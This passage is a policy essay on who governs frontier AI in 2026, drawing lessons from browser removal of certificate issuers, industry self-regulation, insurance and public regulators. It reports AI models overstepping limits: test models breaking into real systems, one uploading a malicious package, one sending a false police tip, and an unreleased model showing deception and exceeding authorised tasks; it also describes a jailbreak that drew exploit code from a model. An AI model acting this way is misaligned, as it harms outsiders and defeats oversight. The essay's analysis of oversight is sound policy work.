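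Punishing an issuer is also relatively easy for a browser maker. When Chrome dropped Entrust, websites had to do the work of finding a new issuer, whereas a network that filters routes has to do that work itself. The browser maker's main risk is that users will blame it for error messages they don't see in other browsers. Google raised this concern over Symantec, and it helps explain why a large issuer got so much more time than a small one.

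### Are browser makers accountable?

In a comment on Mozilla's announcement about DigiNotar, a reader named Ken Dawber objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" without a fair trial, and that innocent customers would suffer. Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla developer, replied that DigiNotar had no right to be included in Mozilla's products, that leaving it there would endanger far more people, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

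The argument about danger is convincing for DigiNotar, since nobody could tell its false certificates from its genuine ones. The argument about choice is weaker, because users can change browsers but an issuer can't do without Chrome's users. Google also runs its own issuer, so it is judging its competitors.

Making decisions openly answers part of the objection. Google debated Symantec's removal in public and moved the first deadline from August 2017 to April 2018. But it did not promise to do the same in later cases, and it noted that Apple and Microsoft do not discuss such decisions publicly in advance. One participant in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020), a discussion on the forum's mailing list, complained that Apple had announced its 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes by email without updating its published policy. Google still makes some rules alone. From September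 2027 Chrome will accept only two top-level keys from each issuer, and DigiCert scheduled a change to its certificates for November 2026 to prepare.

A public regulator would be more accountable, but it might not judge better. In 2011 the Dutch government vouched for DigiNotar's certificates, then had to withdraw that assurance a few days later. An independent appeal body would be a smaller change. It could hear cases like Entrust's, where there was time for a hearing, while browser makers could still act at once in an emergency like DigiNotar's.

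### Arrest, evidence and compensation

Removing DigiNotar from browsers stopped the false certificates from working, but it did not catch the intruder. Dutch police and prosecutors had investigators collect evidence for a possible criminal case. The intruder had used an outside computer to hide the source of the attack, and investigators examined that computer only after an official request for assistance. Its records pointed to addresses in Iran, beyond the reach of the Dutch police. The Dutch state also took over DigiNotar's operations, which no browser maker could have done.

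Neither scheme compensates victims. The people in Iran whose email the attacker may have read got nothing from DigiNotar's removal, and the bankrupt company would have had little to pay them. In 2018 thieves diverted traffic meant for Amazon's domain name service and stole cryptocurrency. Filtering might have stopped the theft, but recovering the money would have taken police and courts.

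## Frontier AI in 2026: which rules are private and which are public

No private body can shut a frontier AI developer out of the market the way browser makers shut out Entrust. The developers mostly write their own safety rules and choose who checks them. Public authorities have gained real powers since 2025, but these are split between the European Union and American states. US federal officials have relied on a law written for other purposes. The table shows how private and public bodies divided the five functions of governance in early December 2026.

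| Function | Private bodies | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Company safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum's advice | EU and state laws, a classified federal threshold |
| Checking | Internal teams, evaluators and auditors that the company invites | The European Commission, government testing institutes |
| Settling disputes | No common body | Courts, or private talks with officials |
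| Punishing breaches | Bad publicity, lost customers | Fines, limits on sales, export controls |
| Harm to outsiders | The company's own disclosures and repairs | Criminal law, lawsuits by victims |

### Company frameworks and outside testers

Most leading developers publish a safety framework. It lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company promises to put in place before releasing such a model. The company sets the thresholds for these abilities, tests its own models against them and can rewrite the document.

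Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Members share information about threats and publish advice on good practice, but the forum does not inspect or fine them. The chemical industry's association at least required its members to assess themselves every year.

Outside research groups such as METR and Apollo Research test some models before release. These groups can find problems the developer missed, but the developer decides which models they can test and for how long.

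### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four steps that each company should take:

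- set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways
- have an internal team check that the controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties, though it leaves open that it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They quote a critic, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race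 between developers will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

The companies had a shared reputation to protect, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) cites a poll from that month in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

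Trump promised to name an overseer within days and spoke of a board of about ten people. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, in charge of a new task force. The task force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. The administration does not appear to have appointed the board.

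The accord gave no dates, so the task force met the six companies on 3 December to set some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. These deadlines are also voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

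The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and each company writes its own. Like Responsible Care's auditors after 2005, these auditors can confirm that a company follows its plan but can't demand a better one. The company also chooses the auditor, as Boeing chose its representatives.

The accord also does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer, because none of them signed it. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, might be able to enforce the accord. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, sometimes by breaking public promises. It has not yet tried this with the accord, and a breach would be hard to prove because the wording is so broad.

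### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

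Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted with advice from companies and others. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that stays out must still meet the legal duties another way, whereas a chemical maker that stayed out of Responsible Care had no legal duty to meet the programme's aims.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

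SB 53 is a form of management-based regulation. It makes the promises in a company's framework binding, but only until the company changes them. After an important change, the company has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar aims. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027.

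### Voluntary federal testing

The United States has no comparable federal law. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, Representative Lori Trahan complains that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. The federal government instead relies on agreements with developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers.

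On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on access to new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to attack computer systems. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

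Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The public has not seen the framework, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) says that only a select group of companies will know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says that much of the industry does not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are.

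A developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. This is a reason to keep the tests secret, but not the whole procedure. A small developer cannot prepare for rules it has not read, while its three largest competitors helped to shape them.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could force a model off the market without a law on AI. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners working on computer defence.

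Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using both versions, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

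The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product.

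Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. When it gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other companies could repeat the test, while nobody outside the government can examine the government's reasons.

The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to important models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began.

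The government acted within three days of the release, partly because it did not have to publish its evidence or hold a hearing first. Alpine Securities, by contrast, stayed in business for years while FINRA, the SEC and the courts considered its expulsion.

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI changed its plans and limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited until July for approval of a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only and contradicted the June order's statement that it created no licensing requirement.

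The legal contradiction is weaker than it looks, because that denial covers only one section of the order and the export controls probably came from a separate law. The practical argument is stronger, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its main product overnight is unlikely to refuse a request from the same government. But two cases in one month do not show how officials have treated later models, and the framework's secrecy makes that hard to find out.

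The episode also led to an attempt at private rule-making, in which Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily people could find it. This is mainly a coordination standard, since companies and officials gain from measuring severity in the same way. But a developer that scores its own jailbreaks has a reason to call them minor, so somebody else should check the scores.

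### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress disagree about how much of this work should be public. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a law. Under these principles, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set safety standards. The government and private groups would test models continuously, independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to report serious failures.

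A committee aide suggested dividing the tests by expertise. Government specialists would test whether a model could help design a nuclear or biological weapon, because those tests require secret knowledge. Private testers could examine whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Cantwell's principles leave the penalties for later negotiation.

Earlier in the year Cantwell had co-sponsored a milder bill by the Republican Todd Young, which would establish CAISI in law and have it write voluntary testing standards. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, has spoken of a role for "independent judges" and wants a federal standard to deal with the differing state laws. If Congress replaced the state laws with voluntary standards, American developers would lose their only domestic legal duty to follow their own safety frameworks.

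Two other bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, were before Congress by late summer. The Center for American Progress calls them early attempts to deal with frontier risks. It wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with public disclosure and judicial review, neither of which applied to the Fable 5 order.

### Whether voluntary promises hold

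The 2026 accord had a precedent in the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, which included testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

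These scores probably understate what the companies did, because a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. But an outsider cannot tell such a company from one that does nothing. The accord's external auditors could help if they published their findings, but none of the accord's four steps requires them to.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment in its safety framework to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Railways faced the same problem with safer couplers. The argument may be correct, but the decision also shows that one company's promise is worth little once competition makes it hard to keep. A rule that applied to all developers would remove this reason for abandoning such a promise.

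OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for self-restraint. The company halted the model's planned release the day before the accord, although no law required it to. Rugaber and colleagues mention the halt without naming the model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, reportedly showing more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

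The decision probably cost OpenAI less than a real pause would have, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. Companies may be less willing to withhold a model that works well for customers but endangers other people.

### Models that entered other people's systems

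In 2026 several companies' models harmed outsiders during safety tests. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed or confirmed that models under test had entered outside systems.

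Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers. Britain's government testers reported another Claude case, which suggests that public testing can find incidents as well as dangerous abilities. Internal monitoring was sometimes slow. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

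Developers can have a reason to stay silent about such incidents. Suppose that admitting a break-in costs a company $20 million in lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the victim finds out and the scandal costs it $60 million. Silence therefore costs $15 million on average, which is less than admitting the break-in. A $1 million fine for hiding the incident would raise that average only to $15.25 million. A $100 million fine, which European law allows for a company with a turnover above about $3.3 billion, would raise it to $40 million, making disclosure the cheaper choice. The companies that came forward in 2026 may have put more value on their reputations, or thought the victims were likely to find out anyway.

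California's law might not have required the developers to report the break-ins. It defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, or by a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and a break-in that only exposes or damages data would usually fall outside the definition.

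American prosecutors would also have difficulty. The June order told them to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to enter a computer illegally, but the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, and a company that misconfigured a test did not intend a break-in. The victims could sue for negligence if they knew what had happened and could prove their losses. The accord asks companies to prevent such intrusions, but none of its four steps requires them to notify or compensate the victims.

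The European Commission has the strongest powers, and it may soon use them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the incidents because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", so the Commission may have to decide whether that phrase applies to a simulation that a company connected to the internet by mistake.

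## Proposals for AI modelled on the earlier cases

Most proposals for governing frontier AI draw on existing institutions in other fields. Most of these proposals follow one of four designs, which differ mainly in who tests a model and who can stop its release.

| Design | Who tests models | Who can stop a release | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised industry body | The body's own staff | The body, with appeal to a federal agency | FINRA |
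| Competing private regulators | Licensed private firms | The firm a developer has chosen, if the scheme is compulsory | Stock exchanges, private certifiers |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, by refusing cover | Boiler insurers, the nuclear mutual NEIL |
| Public regulator | Government staff, perhaps with private help | A government agency | Steamboat inspectors, the FAA |

### A supervised industry body

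Thomas (2026) sets out a detailed plan for an AI version of FINRA in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. The plan starts from the same problem that the railways had with safer couplers. A developer that tests for longer releases its model later and loses customers, so it has reason to accept a strict rule only if its competitors must follow it too. Under the plan, Congress would therefore require every frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) overseen by a federal agency.

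Thomas's second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), explains how the body would work. Any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. Only a handful of models on the market reach that threshold. The supervising agency would set the threshold, because members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. The body's staff would audit developers from the choice of training data onwards. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone could use it, even inside the company that built it. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

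Thomas worries that members would write one adequate set of rules and then stop. The agency could therefore order the body to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was poor. No agency had that power over the association behind Responsible Care, whose pollution code set no targets.

In July 2026, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a gentler start in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The testing body would define frontier models by their test scores instead of the computing power used to train them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if one became necessary. Kahn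 (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise plan for making the tests compulsory.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped to develop another version, in which the body would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal, it was unclear what the tests would cover, who would pay for them and what the SEC would do. Thomas doubts that the SEC could judge tests for cyber or biological threats, and would build the supervising agency around CAISI, the government's existing centre for testing AI. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials also circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO for AI, but that it stalled. Thomas thinks only Congress could make membership compulsory, so the order probably could not have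 created more than a voluntary body.

Many critics fear regulatory capture. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (2026) accepts a self-regulatory organization as one part of AI regulation but warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares developers that fund their own evaluators with the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

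Thomas replies that independent governors should outnumber industry ones by two or three, and that each new independent governor should need approval from a majority of each group. This would keep out people whom the companies distrust, but would also let the companies block anyone they expected to be strict. Suppose a board has seven independent governors and five from industry. Three industry governors could reject every replacement for a departing independent governor, and once three independent seats were empty, industry would have a majority of five to four. The law would need to let somebody else fill a seat that stayed empty too long.

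Funding raises a similar difficulty. Thomas would charge cloud computing providers instead of developers, so that no single developer could threaten the budget. But three of the largest providers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also build AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations article would keep industry money out of defining what "safe" means and let companies pay only for shared testing equipment. That would protect the standards better, but it would need another source of money.

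Thomas also expects members to want their rivals inspected, because any rule costs some companies more than others. That may be true of many rules, but Nasdaq's dealers all gained from the same wide spreads and did not report one another. AI developers could likewise all gain from an easy test.

The Constitution limits how much power a self-regulatory body can have. Courts have accepted FINRA's powers because the SEC supervises it. The Cato Institute argues that an AI body would need similar supervision, with the approvals and appeals that self-regulation is supposed to avoid. Cato prefers several smaller bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. For example, a body for cyberattacks could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. These bodies would test models and update standards,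 but a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to block a release.

This would reserve the slowest procedures for the decisions that cost a company most. But a general-purpose model would have to satisfy several bodies at once, and a new kind of danger might fall under none of them. The institute would have CAISI set the common thresholds, which would help with new dangers only if CAISI noticed them.

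Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, makes a broader objection based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause sets out how officials who exercise executive power must be appointed, usually through the president and the Senate, and FINRA's staff are not appointed that way. The judge in the Alpine Securities case rejected a similar argument, but Alpine plans to appeal. Congress could lower the risk for an AI body by leaving fines and bans to the supervising agency.

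Antitrust law is a more manageable obstacle. Developers that agreed among themselves to delay their models might break the Sherman Act, so Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would need legal protection. Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for cooperation on safety. Until Congress does, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield the companies from antitrust liability. Any exception would have to be narrow, because a cartel could present almost any delay or limit on output as a safety measure.

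### Competing private regulators

Clark and Hadfield's "regulatory markets" would have several private regulators instead of one industry body. The government would set required results, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license regulators able to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to reach the required level of safety, much as stock exchanges with different rules compete for listings.

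Dean Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that joined a certified private body would gain protection from some lawsuits. If the government withdrew the body's certificate, all its members would lose that protection. California's SB 813, a bill still pending in April 2026, would also offer legal benefits to developers that passed checks by licensed private organisations.

The danger is that developers will choose lenient regulators. Suppose a new model has one serious fault. A strict regulator costs the developer $50 million in fees and delay and has a 10 percent chance of missing the fault. A lenient one costs $10 million and has a 50 percent chance of missing it. The developer does better with the lenient regulator unless a missed fault would cost it more than $100 million, however much the fault would harm others.

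Protection from lawsuits makes the lenient regulator more attractive, because it lowers what the developer would pay for a missed fault. Ball's collective penalty has the opposite effect, because it gives each member a reason to keep the others careful. But Thomas points out that the scheme also allows specialised bodies with few members, which would have little of this peer pressure.

Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to revoke the licence of a private regulator that allows too much harm. This works when failures happen often enough for the government to count them. For rare disasters, the government could judge the private tests only by running its own, and Thomas objects that this would duplicate the work.

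An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose their own auditors. The state required heavily polluting factories to commission regular environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe how they worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories over two years. Auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

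Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Once auditors became more honest, average factory emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

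Because factories were assigned to the new system at random, this is much stronger evidence than the comparisons of Responsible Care's members with other chemical companies. But most of the changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The engineers could also check an auditor by measuring emissions from the same chimney against a fixed legal limit. AI has few such limits, but a supervisor could still check AI auditors by giving them a model that it knows has a hidden flaw and seeing whether they find it.

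The Gujarat result creates a problem for regulatory markets, since the reform took away the customer's choice of auditor and the resulting price competition. Private regulators could instead compete for licences, with the government assigning each developer a regulator and paying the regulators from a common fund. This would keep some of the reward for inventing better tests. The September accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform.

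### Compulsory catastrophe insurance

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out when insurance reduces harm instead of making policyholders careless. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the answer. In this framework, insurance has the most potential when a company would not take proper care on its own, for instance because it could not pay for all the damage it might cause or because it underestimates rare disasters. How far insurance helps then depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

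Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer, but probably not without a law. The law would require developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses, and would encourage a specialist insurer or a mutual owned by its policyholders. It would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only that developer.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The damage averages $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, which averages $50 million a year. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of damage a year but save the developer only $25 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. An insurer that had to pay the full $1 trillion would charge about $1 billion a year,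 or $500 million with the safeguard, so buying the safeguard would save the developer money.

No private insurer could pay $1 trillion. Thomas notes that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. With a policy of that size, the safeguard would save the insurer only $250,000 a year. British boiler insurance had the same weakness when owners bought policies of about £100. A mutual could also collect money from its members after a disaster, but twelve members worth $50 billion each would have only $600 billion between them, even if the disaster left the other eleven unharmed.

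NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, is an imperfect precedent for Trout's proposal because it insures damage to its members' own plants, which they already want to avoid, whereas the worst AI accidents would mostly harm other people. Insurers would take account of that harm only if the law made developers liable for it.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are sceptical because of the record of cyber insurance. With Daniel Woods, they found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers often direct the investigation after a computer break-in and discourage written reports because these could help someone sue the client. Insurers therefore learn little about which precautions work. Thomas adds that, after decades of failure, cyber insurers have recently reduced their customers' risk, but mainly by requiring long-established precautions such as prompt software updates.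 There is no comparable list of precautions for controlling the newest AI models.

Trout's framework suggests a partial reply. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of ordinary businesses and cannot afford to study each one closely, but a mutual with a dozen members could employ specialists to inspect them all. It could also require members to share incident reports as a condition of cover. These measures would make a mutual a better inspector than most cyber insurers, although it would still have to guess the odds of a catastrophe when setting prices.

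### A public regulator with its own testers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to model AI regulation on the FAA's control of aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model that failed. The testers could work for a public agency or for licensed private organisations, so the plan is also compatible with a regulatory market.

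Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would also put evaluators inside each company and let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators and promised them access similar to an employee's.

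Evaluators inside AI companies would address a problem like one of the failures behind the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing did not know that Boeing had made MCAS far more powerful. An evaluator present during development could report such a change while there was still time to test it. Boeing's engineers were also present, but Boeing paid them, so the government should choose and pay the evaluators.

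In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to set up a new expert agency. They use "regulatory debt" to mean the problems that build up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline are an example.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a cool reception outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He had been more favourable to Hassabis's industry body, which he thought better than direct regulation. Amodei's earlier essay on pacing drew criticism from the left. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and observed that Anthropic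 was winning the race it wanted to slow.

A slowdown could protect the leading company's position, but that is a stronger objection to letting Anthropic set the pace than to a law that also binds Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which improves the chances of a law, though the White House might still resist one.

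Stein and colleagues compared nine existing auditing regimes to work out which AI tests public bodies should run. They recommend public testers for the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. These tests involve sensitive information, and developers' safety claims are expensive for outsiders to verify. Under public supervision, private auditors could check companies' management and security and run simpler tests based only on a model's responses. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff.

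The comparison covers nine deliberately chosen regimes, which are too few to establish a general rule. It describes how public and private bodies share the work but does not measure how many accidents each arrangement prevents. A regime's formal structure can also be misleading, as when the FAA delegated work on MCAS to Boeing.

Recruiting enough public testers would be difficult. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. Congress could let an agency pay that much and charge the industry for it, but Thomas argues that Congress has repeatedly given such freedom to SROs and never to an ordinary regulator. CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. A strict rule against hiring from developers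 would exclude many of the people best able to test their models.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can employ capable testers, although the institute cannot order a model off the market. Political interference may be harder to prevent in America, where the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore thinks an SRO's board would be more independent than any agency. Amodei would limit the government's power to the four named dangers and add protections against favouritism.

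### Few accidents and permanent harm

Boiler insurers and inspectors could learn from hundreds of explosions a year. AI models have broken into other companies' systems during tests, but they have not yet caused a catastrophe that could be used to estimate the risk. A short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, as it is for nuclear reactors. If each of 60 model releases had carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, developers would still have had about a 55 percent chance of avoiding one.

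The lack of data most affects insurers, who have to set a price, and governments that license private regulators based on their results. A public agency or an SRO can require particular precautions without knowing the exact risk, but it still needs to know which precautions work. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that there is no settled method for assessing frontier models. Models soon become too capable for the standard tests, and testers often do not report how uncertain their results are.

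Most of the earlier institutions also improved after people had died. Congress strengthened steamboat inspection in 1852 because the 1838 law had failed. If an AI accident could kill millions of people, a regulator might have no chance to learn from its first serious mistake. The importance of this concern depends on how likely such accidents are. Even Amodei thinks current models still call for regulation like that for aircraft rather than that for weaponizable nuclear material.

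The possibility of permanent harm also affects appeals. Alpine Securities could stay in business while it challenged its expulsion from FINRA, because the authorities could still compensate its customers or close it later. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so a model that fails a test should stay unpublished during an appeal. The decision should have a short deadline, since a wrongly blocked developer could lose its lead over competitors while it waits.

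### Speed and the small number of firms

The engineers' society ASME took about four years to produce its first boiler code. If a developer releases a new model every three months, it may have released four more by the time a rule that takes a year to write is finished. Thomas would let the SRO make minor changes to its tests immediately and give the agency a period in which to suspend them. Larger changes would go through public comment and take months. But a small change to a test can decide whether a model passes, so members would be tempted to call important changes minor. Developers also update models after release, so passing a test once is not enough.

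An AI SRO might have only a dozen members, while FINRA has about 3,200 member firms. INPO's experience with 22 members suggests that a small membership could make inspection easier, and Thomas expects the public to watch a group this small closely. But AI developers compete for customers, which nuclear operators mostly did not do when they founded INPO. Developers will therefore be reluctant to let a rival's employees examine an unreleased model.

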